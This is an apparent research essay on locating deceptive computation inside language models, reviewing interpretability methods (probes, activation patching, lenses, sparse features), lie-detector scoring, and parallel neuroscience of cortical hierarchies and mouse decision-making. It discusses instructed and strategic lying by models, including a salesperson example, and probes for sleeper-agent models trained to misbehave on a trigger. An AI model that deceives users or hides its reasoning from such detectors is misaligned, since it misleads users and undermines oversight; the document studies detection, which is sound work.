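# Do staged processing hierarchies in neural networks make deceptive computation easier or harder to locate?

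## What does it mean to locate a computation in a network?

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through many layers. Each layer is a block of arithmetic that works on the result of the layer before it. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside these layers, and no engineer decides in advance what a given layer will do. Brains also pass information through successive stages. Both are usually described as handling raw detail in early stages and more abstract matters in later ones, and researchers have proposed a sequence of four such stages for language models. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, tries to establish which parts of a network do what.

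One reason to locate a computation is to detect deception. Reading a model's output may not be enough to catch a lie, because a carefully made lie can look exactly like an honest answer, as Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues point out in *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025). If the computation behind a lie were at a predictable depth, an investigator would know where to look. But a claim that deception "lives in the middle layers" could mean that the relevant information originates there, can be read there, or affects the answer there, and each of these can happen at a different depth.

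### How a transformer passes information along

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer then updates every token's vector in two steps. For each token, the attention step assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the token's vector. The feed-forward step works on each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward blocks often transform it and retrieve stored facts.

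For a single token, the whole update is

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here l is the number of the layer, h(l−1) is the token's vector as it enters that layer, a(l) is what attention adds, m(l) is what the feed-forward block adds, and h(l) is the vector that leaves. The feed-forward block works on h(l−1) + a(l), so it has attention's result available. The starting vector h(0) depends on little more than the identity of the token. (The formula leaves out a rescaling operation that most models apply before each step.)

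The plus signs mean that each layer adds to its input rather than replacing it, so after L layers the vector equals h(0) plus everything the attention steps and feed-forward blocks have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies it by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for each possible next token.

Because the contributions add up, a component's output can reach any later component directly, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes. For example, layer 30 can use layer 3's output even if the layers between them do nothing with it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) compares hand-built transformers to a simple program in which each layer sets some variables once and all later layers can read them. Trained networks are messier because they seem to pack many features into overlapping directions,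 and a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative.

### Readable, used, computed

Information is readable at a layer and token position if an outside decoder can recover it from the vector there. The model uses it there if changing it at that point changes the model's output. It is computed where the network first assembles it from information that did not yet have that form.

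The last definition needs a qualification, because the input to a deterministic model fixes everything that happens afterwards, so no layer creates information that was not implicit in the text. *Before the Choice* (2026), which proposes standards of evidence for claims that a model represents its future choices, therefore focuses on how existing information becomes represented, organised and possibly used. For example, the words of a false sentence, together with the facts stored in the network, already determine that it is false. Computing its falsity means combining those words and facts into a variable that later layers can use.

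A toy network shows how the three can differ. It has six layers and must classify a statement as true or false. One token's vector has two coordinates, both starting at 0. The feature coordinate will represent "this statement is false". The answer coordinate determines the output, with a positive value producing "False" and a negative one "True". Layer 2 collects evidence from earlier tokens and adds (1, 0) to the vector if the statement is false or (−1, 0) if it is true. Layer 5 adds twice the feature coordinate to the answer coordinate. The other layers add nothing.

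The table traces a false statement through the network. For a true statement, all the signs reverse. In the last two columns, an experimenter runs the network on a true statement and swaps in a value from the run on the false statement.

| Layer | Adds | State afterwards | Accuracy of a decoder on the state | Does swapping the feature coordinate flip the answer? | Does swapping the layer's own addition flip it? |
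|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 50% | no | no |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 100% | yes | yes |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 100% | yes | no |
| 4 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 100% | yes | no |
| 5 | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | 100% | no | yes |
| 6 | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 100% | no | no |

The decoder's performance jumps at layer 2, where the feature appears, and stays the same through layer 6. It does not change at layer 5, where the network uses the feature, and the decoder can still read the feature perfectly at layer 6, where nothing uses it any more. Someone who tested only layers 3 to 6 could not tell which layer computed the feature or which layer used it. In a real network, noise makes one of these layers score slightly higher than its neighbours, so the "best layer" may be an accident.

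Swapping the entire state is no better. From layer 2 onwards, the swap flips the answer every time, because the state carries everything the rest of the network needs. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports the same problem in TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. On a multiplication task, restoring the full residual stream after any layer recovered about 100% of the prediction, so the result doesn't show where the multiplication happens.

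Flat curves also appear in language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) trained decoders at each layer to predict how cognitively demanding a prompt was. Accuracy rose and then stayed level, and the paper concludes that the residual stream preserves the estimate and later layers do not keep recomputing it. That is plausible, but the curve would look the same if later layers did recompute the estimate. One remedy is to decode from each layer's own addition, h(l+1) − h(l), as *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) does with abstract rules. In the toy network, this would narrow the five candidate layers to layers 2 and 5, but it would not show which of them computes the feature and which uses it.

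### Probes

The decoder in these examples is usually a linear probe. A researcher collects vectors from one layer, labels each with the property of interest (true or false, say), and fits a weighted sum of its entries to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the property is readable at that layer in a simple form. Failure is less informative, because the layer might hold the information in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

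A probe can also succeed because the property correlates with something easier to detect, such as word frequency, or because the probe is flexible enough to fit noise. A standard check is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. Even if the probe does well on this check, the network may not use the information. Barez and colleagues accept probes for comparing how strongly different layers encode a property and for suggesting hypotheses, but not as evidence that the model uses the property.

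A probe can still locate a computation approximately. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) probed a single direction in the vectors of Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both images and text. The probe was perfectly accurate at layer 5, where intervening along the same direction had its largest effect. But the probe was informative from layer 0 to layer 15, and its results did not single out layer 5.

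### Patching and ablation

To find out what a network uses, an investigator has to change something. Activation patching, described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), overwrites some internal activity during one run with activity saved from a run on a different input. It is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example in which a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the vector at one layer and one token position with the vector from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that vector was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. Repeating this for every layer and position gives a map of where patching changes the answer.

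Locating a computation means identifying both its layer and its token position, and the token position is easy to forget. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) examined a model that has to match a name to a description, swapped the name, and then tried to repair the answer by copying back vectors from the original run. Copying the vectors at the name restored 0.93 of the correct answer's margin at layer 12 and 0.90 at layer 15, but only 0.56 at layer 16, 0.17 at layer 20, and nothing by layer 24. Over the same layers, the information had moved to a separate marker token, where copying repaired the answer completely. An experimenter who copied vectors only at the name would have wrongly concluded that the model stopped using this information around layer 20.

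In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compare patching with probing in a 12-layer vision transformer that they trained to count up to ten black shapes on a grid without error. They patched the vector for one square from an image with two shapes into the same square in an image with one. In the middle layers, this changed the model's count from 1 to 2, although the image still showed only one shape. Probes could barely read the count from those same vectors. In the final layers, probes read it with over 90% accuracy, but patching had no effect. Probes could read the count by the middle layers from the special token that collects a summary of the image, but patching that token changed the answer only in the last layers. This is one small model on artificial images, and with more shapes patching often restored only part of the count. Still, the result is hard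 to dismiss, because the layers where probes could best read the count from the squares' vectors were not the layers where patching those vectors changed the answer.

Ablation, a blunter intervention than patching, switches a component off by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and measures how behaviour changes. It tests whether the component is necessary for a behaviour, while patching tests whether a piece of activity is enough to produce it. Huan and colleagues apply ablation to lying by looking for the component whose removal most increases the probability of a truthful answer. If removing a component has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the component isn't involved, since networks often have several routes to the same output and another route may take over.

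Both methods have further weaknesses. Patching cannot reveal computation that the two chosen prompts share. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the conclusions can change depending on how the experimenter corrupts the input and measures success. Interventions, especially zero ablation, can also push activity outside the range that the network produces by itself, as *reward-lens* (2026) warns.

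None of this shows where a computation starts. A component can have a large effect under patching because it gathers and amplifies signals from upstream, as layer 5 does in the toy network. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find the source. They take a base model and a copy further trained to follow instructions, give both the same input, and transplant one component's weights from the trained copy into the base model. If the internal state associated with following the instruction reappears, that component is a candidate source. They found candidate sources in shallow layers, attention heads in the middle layers that combined and routed the signal, and later components that turned it into text. The method needs a matched pair of models, and it finds only what the extra training changed.

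### The logit lens and sparse features

The logit lens is a shortcut for reading the residual stream. It applies the unembedding matrix to the vector at an intermediate layer, which gives the tokens the network would have predicted if it had stopped there. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (Brothers, Tien and colleagues, 2024) used it on GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, and found that through almost the whole network, the typical layer moved the prediction a little closer to the right last word of an English idiom. Because the change was gradual, the answer did not appear at any single layer.

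The logit lens reads every layer as if it used the last layer's code, which early layers often do not. An unreadable result at layer 5 may mean that the layer uses a different code, not that the content is missing. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes vectors that steer a model's behaviour even though the logit lens cannot read them. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a replacement, the Jacobian lens, which estimates the average effect of each layer's activity on the words the model produces now or later. Its readings are still mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and near the end they shift to the word the model is about to produce. A LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports trouble reproducing the method on GPT-2, an older model. A finding of "abstract thoughts in the middle layers"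 therefore partly reflects which layers the lens can read.

Sparse features are meant to be better units than single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a layer's vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands, and many of those directions have a recognisable meaning. If f is how active a feature is and d is its direction, an experimenter can ablate the feature by subtracting f × d from the residual stream. Features from the residual stream describe what is present at a layer, including information from earlier layers. A transcoder learns to produce the feed-forward block's output from its input, so its features are closer to what that layer contributes. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses these features to trace chains of features through a model.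 Both methods approximate the network, so their features can miss part of what it does.

Breaking a probe into sparse features allows finer tests than using the probe alone. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) did this at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with a truth probe and instructions to the model to answer factual questions deceptively. Of the 16 features with the most weight in the probe, only two were among the 16 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the answer flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many features were ablated. Ablating features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. All these features were at the same layer, so an investigator can choose the right layer and still examine the wrong activity. The flips also did not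 make the model honest, because nearly all of them went from "True" to "False" regardless of the facts.

### Scoring a detector

Studies of deception usually report a detector's quality as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores above a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose a probe gives three deceptive answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two honest answers 0.5 and 0.2. The deceptive answer scores higher in five of the six deceptive-honest pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

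AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold, so it is useful for comparing layers but less useful for judging whether a detector would work in practice. Suppose that 10 answers in 10,000 are deceptive, and that a detector catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. It raises about 100 false alarms for nine correct detections, yet its AUROC can still be very high.

A high AUROC also does not show what the detector has picked up. Barez and colleagues describe probes that scored above 0.99 at detecting when "sleeper agent" models, which researchers had trained to misbehave on a trigger, were about to misbehave. The probes came from contrasts as simple as answering "yes" or "no" to a question about doing something dangerous. Such a probe may be all an alarm needs, but it leaves the mechanism and its depth in the network unknown.

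### When a false answer is a deception

Deception here means output intended to make someone believe what the system itself represents as false or misleading. A false answer alone does not qualify, because the model may have no correct representation, or may have one and fail to use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model picked the wrong value from its prompt, and found that a probe on the final layer could still recover the right one 74% of the time, about 37 times chance. In those cases the right value was present but the model did not use it. A naive lie detector that looks for any mismatch between internal representation and output would flag this slip as a lie.

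Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, used confidence to classify mismatches between a model's output and a probe on its internal state. In one example, a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.70 when asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, while the probe favoured "no". They called a mismatch confabulation when the model answered wrongly and the probe was uncertain, so that the model was filling a gap with a plausible answer. They reserved "deception", in quotation marks, for cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong, which were rare in most of their tests on two older models. They made no claim about intent even in these cases, because deception between people involves representing what the other person thinks, and a mismatch alone cannot show that a model does this.

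A model that role-plays a pirate at a user's request says many false things without trying to mislead the user. This difference between role-play and deception may be visible in the model's internal activity. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that when Claude played another character, the word "fictional" appeared in the lens's reading of that activity. But a probe trained to distinguish honest statements from false ones might react to both fiction and deceit.

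Most laboratory work uses instructed lies. Huan and colleagues prompt a model with "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" and compare the result with an ordinary answer. They contrast this with an implicit setting, strategic deception, in which the model acts as a salesperson who must sell a product at any cost and nothing in the prompt asks for falsehood. Instructed lies are easy to produce in quantity and easy to label, but the person who receives the lie asked for it, so nobody need be fooled. A signal that separates instructed lies from honest answers could reflect only that the prompt asks for a wrong answer.

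Suppose the salesperson is selling a vacuum cleaner whose battery lasts twenty minutes, and a customer asks whether it will run for an hour. A strategic lie seems to require:

- a representation of the truth, here the twenty minutes, since without it a wrong answer is an error or a guess;
- a representation of the listener's belief: the customer does not know the figure and would accept a different one;
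- a goal that the false belief would serve, in this case the sale;
- a choice to depart from the truth, whether by a flat falsehood, a half-truth or leaving the figure out.

An instructed lie needs only the truth and the departure from it, because the instruction replaces the other ingredients. In a strategic lie, each ingredient could appear at its own layer and token position. The battery life might become available at the product's name and the goal at the salesperson's instructions, thousands of tokens before the answer. Within a single pass through the layers, a choice that depends on both has to come after the versions of them it uses. This order loosens once the model writes out its reasoning, because every written token is fed back into the network, and a conclusion from layer 30 becomes an input to layer 1. The four ingredients also need not exist as separate parts. Training might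 have rewarded a particular false claim so often that the model produces it by habit, without working out what the customer believes.

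## Where do abstract variables and decisions appear in the brain?

Neuroscientists have looked for abstract variables and decisions in hundreds of brain areas, and their results only partly support the idea that these appear late in processing. The idea seems natural because a brain or a network has to combine many pieces of input to represent a goal or a listener's belief. It comes largely from earlier research on vision. Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru (2023), in *How deep is the brain?*, trace the layered design of deep networks back to the discovery that successive areas of the visual cortex respond to increasingly abstract features.

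### The cortical hierarchy

Anatomists divide the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, into areas. Signals from the eyes pass through the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head. The ventral stream, the main route for recognising objects, runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex. The dorsal stream runs upwards from V1 to the parietal cortex and, in the traditional account, processes where things are and how to act on them.

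In 1991 Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen used the wiring between the visual areas of macaque monkeys to arrange them in a hierarchy. Each area has six sheets of cells, which anatomists also call layers, but these are not successive steps like the layers of a network. Felleman and Van Essen classed fibres that end mainly in the fourth sheet as ascending, fibres that avoid it as descending, and fibres that end across all the sheets as lateral. Placing every area above those that send it ascending fibres gives an order with V1 at the bottom. Electrical recordings fitted this order. Suzuki and colleagues note that neurons in higher areas respond to larger parts of the visual field and start responding later.

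Neurons at different stages also respond to different properties of an image. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe recordings from two stages of the macaque's face-processing areas. Activity at the earlier stage was similar for different faces seen from the same angle, while activity at the later stage was similar for the same face seen from different angles. Two photographs of one person can differ far more, pixel by pixel, than photographs of two people in the same pose, so the later stage groups images by identity, which the raw image does not show directly.

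Taylor, Hobbs and colleagues (2015), in *The global landscape of cognition*, looked for the same gradient across the whole brain. They divided it into 188 regions and ranked these by depth, meaning how weakly each connects to the areas that first receive sensory input. They then used about 17,000 brain-imaging experiments, roughly a quarter of the literature, to rank mental functions by the depth of the regions each one activated. More abstract functions tended to lie deeper, and the ranking resembled the judgements of nearly 500 people who rated the same functions as abstract or concrete. This is good evidence for an average trend. But depth here is a statistical distance in a network full of loops, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow, which changes too slowly to show which region was active first.

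Researchers also disagree about which regions are at the top of the hierarchy. Older accounts put the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, at the top. *Inversion of a large-scale circuit model reveals a cortical hierarchy* (2019) contrasts these with accounts in which several association networks, each spread over much of the cortex, share the top level. If the second view is right, the most abstract stage spans many regions.

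### Categories and colours in early areas

On the standard view, early visual areas leave categories such as "animal" and "object" entangled (no weighted sum of the neurons' activity separates them), and later areas untangle them. Kramer, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization*, tested this by recording from a few dozen neurons at a time in V1 and V4 while three monkeys looked at pictures of animals and objects. The monkeys also saw "texforms", scrambled versions of pictures that keep some of the texture and curvature but can't be identified by people.

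Linear decoders could distinguish animals from objects in both V1 and V4, for ordinary pictures and for texforms. They could also distinguish things that are large in real life from things that are small, although all the pictures were the same size. The exception was texforms in V1, where they could decode real-world size in only 7 of 17 recording sessions. The category information probably arrived with the first wave of signals rather than as feedback from later areas, because the decoders did about as well on the first 100 milliseconds of the response as on later activity.

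V1 probably doesn't represent whether something is alive in the sense that matters here. Animals tend to have curvier shapes than manufactured objects, and a decoder can use this difference to guess the category, just as a probe on a language model can succeed by detecting word frequency. Kramer and colleagues attribute their result to simple visual features that vary with category. Decoders they trained on ordinary pictures also worked on texforms, though less well, but texforms preserve those same features. A better test would use curvy tools and boxy animals.

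Timing is a further complication. *Temporal asymmetries and interactions between dorsal and ventral visual pathways* (Ayzenberg, Simmons and Behrmann, 2023) reanalysed scalp recordings from 20 people who saw pictures of tools, other objects, insects and birds. Using activity from the dorsal pathway, a decoder could first distinguish the four categories 66 milliseconds after a picture appeared. With activity from the ventral pathway, which is supposed to recognise objects, it could do so only after 94 milliseconds. Dorsal activity also predicted later ventral activity better than ventral activity predicted later dorsal activity.

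The dorsal pathway's lead is less certain than it looks from these numbers. Accuracy at those first moments was about 29%, while guessing would give 25%. When Ayzenberg and colleagues resampled their participants 10,000 times, the dorsal pathway came first in 70.1% of the resamples. They report this as highly significant, but their test treats the resamples as independent observations even though all of them come from the same 20 people. The result is better read as moderate evidence that the dorsal pathway comes first, though it agrees with the direct recordings they cite from monkeys and patients.

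Decoding from an early visual area can mislead even when it is reliable, as studies of colour show. In an fMRI study by Brouwer and Heeger, which Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe, activity in V1 distinguished colours well, but the differences between its activity patterns did not match how different the colours look to people. In V4 they did, so similar-looking colours had similar patterns. (Decoding from V1 is not always so good. In *Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices*, the decoding of eight hues improved from V1 to V2 to V4.) The arrangement of the patterns matters because other areas can easily group items with similar patterns and ignore the differences between them.

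### The geometry of an abstract variable

In *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a test of abstraction. They train a decoder on some conditions and test it on the others, whereas an ordinary decoding study trains on some trials from every condition and tests on the remaining trials. They call the decoder's average accuracy across the different choices of left-out conditions cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP). A variable counts as abstract if its CCGP is reliably higher than it would be if the conditions' activity patterns were in random positions.

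Their second measure, shattering dimensionality, captures flexibility. It is the average accuracy of linear decoders over every way of dividing the conditions into two equal groups. A high value means that a linear decoder could make almost any distinction, including ones without a name.

An example with four points shows how the two measures differ. Suppose a task has two contexts, 1 and 2, and each trial ends with a reward (+) or without one (−). For each of the four conditions, the average firing rates of three neurons give a point in three-dimensional space. A linear decoder divides this space with a plane. For CCGP, assume the decoder trains on two points and places its plane halfway between them, perpendicular to the line joining them. We can split the four points into two pairs in three ways: by context, by reward, or by a mixed split that groups 1+ with 2− and 1− with 2+.

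| Arrangement | 1+ | 1− | 2+ | 2− | CCGP for context | CCGP for reward | Shattering dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | (0, 0, 0) | (4, 4, 0) | (4, 0, 4) | (0, 4, 4) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Two clusters | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| Square | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (4, 4, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Bent square | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (4, 4, 2) | (4, 0, 0) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

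In the scattered arrangement, every point is equally far from every other, which is roughly true of random activity patterns when there are many neurons. A decoder trained on all four conditions can read context perfectly. But nothing in the arrangement links the two conditions that share a context, so a decoder trained on just the rewarded conditions, 1+ and 2+, can only guess the context of 1− and 2−. Its plane consists of all the points equally far from 1+ and 2+, and both 1− and 2− lie exactly on it.

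Two clusters solve that problem, because a context decoder trained on rewarded trials also works on unrewarded ones. But 1+ and 1− are the same point, so no decoder can tell whether a reward is coming. The square keeps both variables, with context as the first coordinate and reward as the second. A context decoder trained on the rewarded points puts its plane where the first coordinate equals 2, which also classifies both unrewarded points correctly.

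With the square, a plane can separate every split except the mixed one, which groups 1+ with 2− and 1− with 2+. The coordinates of each pair add up to (4, 4, 0), so any weighted sum of the coordinates, plus a constant, has the same total for both pairs. It therefore cannot be positive for both members of one pair and negative for both members of the other. The best plane gets three of the four points right, so the shattering dimensionality is (100 + 100 + 75)/3, or about 92%.

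Lifting one corner out of the plane removes this limit. With 2+ at (4, 4, 2), a plane can make the mixed split, because the score 1 − x/2 − y/2 + 2z is −1 for 1+ and 2− and +1 for 1− and 2+. A context decoder trained on the two rewarded points still generalises to the other two. Its score is 4x + 2z − 10, which gives the correct signs, −10 for 1− and 6 for 2−. The mixed variable is readable but not abstract, because a decoder that learns it from 1+ and 1− gets both 2+ and 2− wrong.

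### A hidden rule in monkeys

Bernardi and colleagues applied these measures to two monkeys performing a task with a hidden rule. A monkey held down a button, saw one of four familiar abstract images, and after a delay had to release the button or keep holding it. Correct responses earned a drink for two of the images and only avoided a time-out for the other two. After 50 to 70 trials, the task switched to a second set of rules, or context, which changed the correct action and the reward for all four images at once. No signal marked the switch, and nothing on the screen identified the current context. Trials in the same context shared only a tendency to occur close together in time.

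The monkeys used this structure. Just after a switch, they usually got the first image wrong, as expected. They then did better than chance on the other images, although they had not yet seen them under the new rules, so they were evidently not relearning each image separately.

The recordings covered 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and in two parts of the prefrontal cortex, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be divided into equal halves in 35 ways, each defining a variable. Just before an image appeared, decoders could recover most of these variables in every area, and shattering dimensionality was between 0.70 and 0.75. Very few variables were abstract. Context and the reward value of the previous trial were abstract in all three areas. The action on the previous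 trial was abstract in the two prefrontal areas but not in the hippocampus, although decoders could still recover it there.

After the image appeared, the value and action of the current trial quickly became abstract in all three areas. Context stayed abstract in the hippocampus but became only weakly abstract in the anterior cingulate cortex. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the CCGP for context fell to chance, although an ordinary decoder could still read context there with about 90% accuracy. Choosing correctly on this task requires combining context with the image, much like the mixed split above, and Bernardi and colleagues suggest that this mixing may disrupt the abstract format. They could not test this because the decision happened too quickly for their analysis. If they are right, a search for an abstract "context" signal would miss it in the prefrontal cortex just when the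 monkey was using it.

The abstract format may matter for behaviour. On trials where the monkey made a mistake, the CCGP for context before the image appeared was lower by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate cortex. Ordinary decoding fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 in the same areas, with two to three times the uncertainty. Bernardi and colleagues contrast the two measures because the drops in ordinary decoding were not significant, but in the two prefrontal areas they were nearly as large as the drops in CCGP. The data therefore link errors to a less abstract code but don't show that ordinary decoding was unaffected.

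All three areas are far from sensory input, so these recordings cannot show whether context is also abstract in early areas such as V1. Bernardi and colleagues tracked the format across stages in a small artificial network with two hidden layers. They trained it to report whether a handwritten digit was odd or even and whether it was larger than 4. The two variables separated somewhat in the first hidden layer and more clearly in the second. In that layer, decoders could read all 35 ways of splitting the eight digits into two equal groups, but only the two splits that the network had learned to report were abstract.

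A study of mice seems to reverse the roles of the areas. Samborska, Butler and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, gave mice a series of problems that had the same logic but used holes in different places. The mouse poked its nose into one hole to start a trial and then chose between two others. One of the two was more likely to give a reward, and the better hole changed from time to time. Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex tended to respond to the same event, such as starting a trial, wherever it took place, while hippocampal activity depended much more on the layout of the holes.

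The two findings can both be true because the studies tested different kinds of generalisation by decoders or neurons. In monkeys, the representation of context generalised across images and rewards within a single familiar task, while in mice, the representation of task events had to generalise across physical layouts. The studies also differed in species and exact prefrontal areas. A claim that an area "contains abstract variables" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which changes the variables generalise across.

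### One decision across the mouse brain

Most studies of decisions record from one or two brain areas the experimenters already suspect are involved. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of 12 laboratories, instead recorded from almost the whole brain during one task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Angelaki, Benson and colleagues, 2025) reports data from 621,733 units across 279 brain areas in 139 mice. A unit is either one neuron or several whose electrical spikes the software could not separate. Of these units, 75,708 passed strict tests for being single neurons.

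On each trial, a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. A correct turn earned water, and a wrong one produced a burst of noise and a two-second wait. The patch's contrast varied, and on some trials it was zero, which made the patch invisible. The mice were right on about 81% of trials.

The main analyses covered 201 regions with enough well-isolated neurons. For each variable, the table shows the number of regions where a decoder could read it and the number where individual neurons responded to it when Angelaki and colleagues held the other variables constant.

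| Variable | Time window | Regions where a decoder could read it | Regions with selective single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the patch | First 100 ms after it appeared | 40 | 19 |
| Choice of left or right | Last 100 ms before the wheel moved | 172 | 120 |
| Reward or noise | First 200 ms after feedback | 198 | 193 |
| Wheel speed | From 200 ms before movement to 1 s after it began | 163 | not tested |

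The side of the patch was represented in fewer brain areas than any other variable, and the signal spread in roughly the classical order. It appeared after about 34 milliseconds in the visual part of the thalamus, 42 in V1, and 57 and 78 in two higher visual areas, and reached parts of the midbrain and hindbrain only after 100 to 120. The signal was brief in the visual areas but built up gradually in the midbrain and hindbrain, as it would if those regions were accumulating evidence for a choice.

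Choice signals did not follow such an orderly route. Some of the earliest appeared at almost the same time in the thalamus and the cortex, and some of the strongest were in the hindbrain, which in the classical account is little more than a relay to the muscles. Feedback could be decoded from activity nearly everywhere, but mice also lick when they are rewarded, and Angelaki and colleagues could not separate the signals for reward from those for licking.

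The number of regions found depends on the method. A third analysis, which pooled neurons from all the mice, found signals for the side of the patch in 104 regions rather than 40 or 19. The decoder does not control for related variables. A well-trained mouse usually turns the wheel in the direction the patch requires, so a region that responds only to the patch will also appear to predict the choice. The comparison of single neurons avoids this problem but can miss a weak signal spread over many cells.

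A readable choice signal also doesn't mean that the region helps to choose. The map covers only activity from before the wheel moves, which rules out sensations caused by the movement, but the signal could still be a copy of the motor command on its way to other areas. Angelaki and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which researchers silenced regions with strong decision-related activity and saw little change in behaviour. Other regions may have taken over, as other components can when part of a network is ablated. In The Transmitter's *Everything everywhere all at once*, the neuroscientist Long Ding says that the information in the map may be present everywhere, but nobody yet knows where the brain uses it.

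In a companion paper, *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025) investigated where the brain represents the mice's expectations. The patch appeared on one side 80% of the time for a block of trials, then the favoured side switched without warning. The mice noticed the pattern, and when the patch was invisible they still chose the rewarded side on 58.7% of trials. An observer who made the best possible estimate of the odds, and chose each side with its estimated probability, would be right on 61.1%. The researchers tried to decode this best estimate from a half-second of brain activity shortly before each patch appeared, when the mouse had nothing to see and was barely moving.

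Decoding the mouse's expectation succeeded in 73 of 242 regions. This count does not correct for the number of tests, so about 12 regions would have passed by chance. A stricter analysis that added imaging data still left 58. These regions ranged from the visual thalamus and V1 to motor areas and the prefrontal cortex. On trials with an invisible patch, the decoded expectation also predicted which way the mouse would turn. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that the brain adds expectations only just before acting.

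Findling and colleagues also examined which regions' activity predicted later activity in others, and found that expectations flow in loops, including from higher areas back to V1. The higher areas, rather than V1, may therefore compute the expectation that an investigator can read in V1 before the next picture appears. In a transformer, later layers can send information back to earlier ones only through the text the model writes.

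### Shallow routes and specialised causes

Some neuroscientists think the hierarchy has received too much attention. Suzuki and colleagues point out that every cortical area also exchanges signals directly with structures beneath the cortex, such as the thalamus and the brainstem. In their "shallow brain hypothesis", the cortex works largely as one giant layer of parallel units, each of which sends its results straight to the centres that select and control actions. In the classical account of how the cortex helps direct the eyes, for example, V1 passes signals to the parietal cortex, which passes them to the frontal eye field. But all three areas also connect directly to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that moves the eyes, so signals from V1 can reach it without passing through the other two.

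Suzuki and colleagues cite two causal experiments. In one, neurons that run directly from V1 to the brainstem were necessary for learning to blink at a visual cue. In the other, similar neurons in the primary touch area were crucial for detecting contact with a whisker. Their hypothesis is that the cortex uses the hierarchy to build abstract features, but behaviour doesn't have to wait for processing to reach the top.

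Lee, Baracco and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *A computational architecture incorporating shallow brain networks* that the hypothesis, which two of them proposed, remains unproven. They built a model with a long cortical route and a short subcortical one and gave it a task from monkey research, in which a cue signals whether to look towards the brighter of two squares or away from it. The model took 189 milliseconds on average to look towards the brighter square and 241 to look away, while monkeys took 179 and 231.

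The match shows that the arrangement could work, but much of it results from the model's design. Lee and colleagues wired the cortical route to switch off the short one whenever the cue meant "look away", so a slower response on those trials was expected. The result was less predictable in a second version of the model, which had to look towards the brighter square. The short route determined the response on most of the easy trials, and the cortical route took over as the squares became harder to tell apart. Lesion studies in macaques are also broadly consistent with the two-route arrangement, since looking away from the square requires cortical areas that looking towards it does not.

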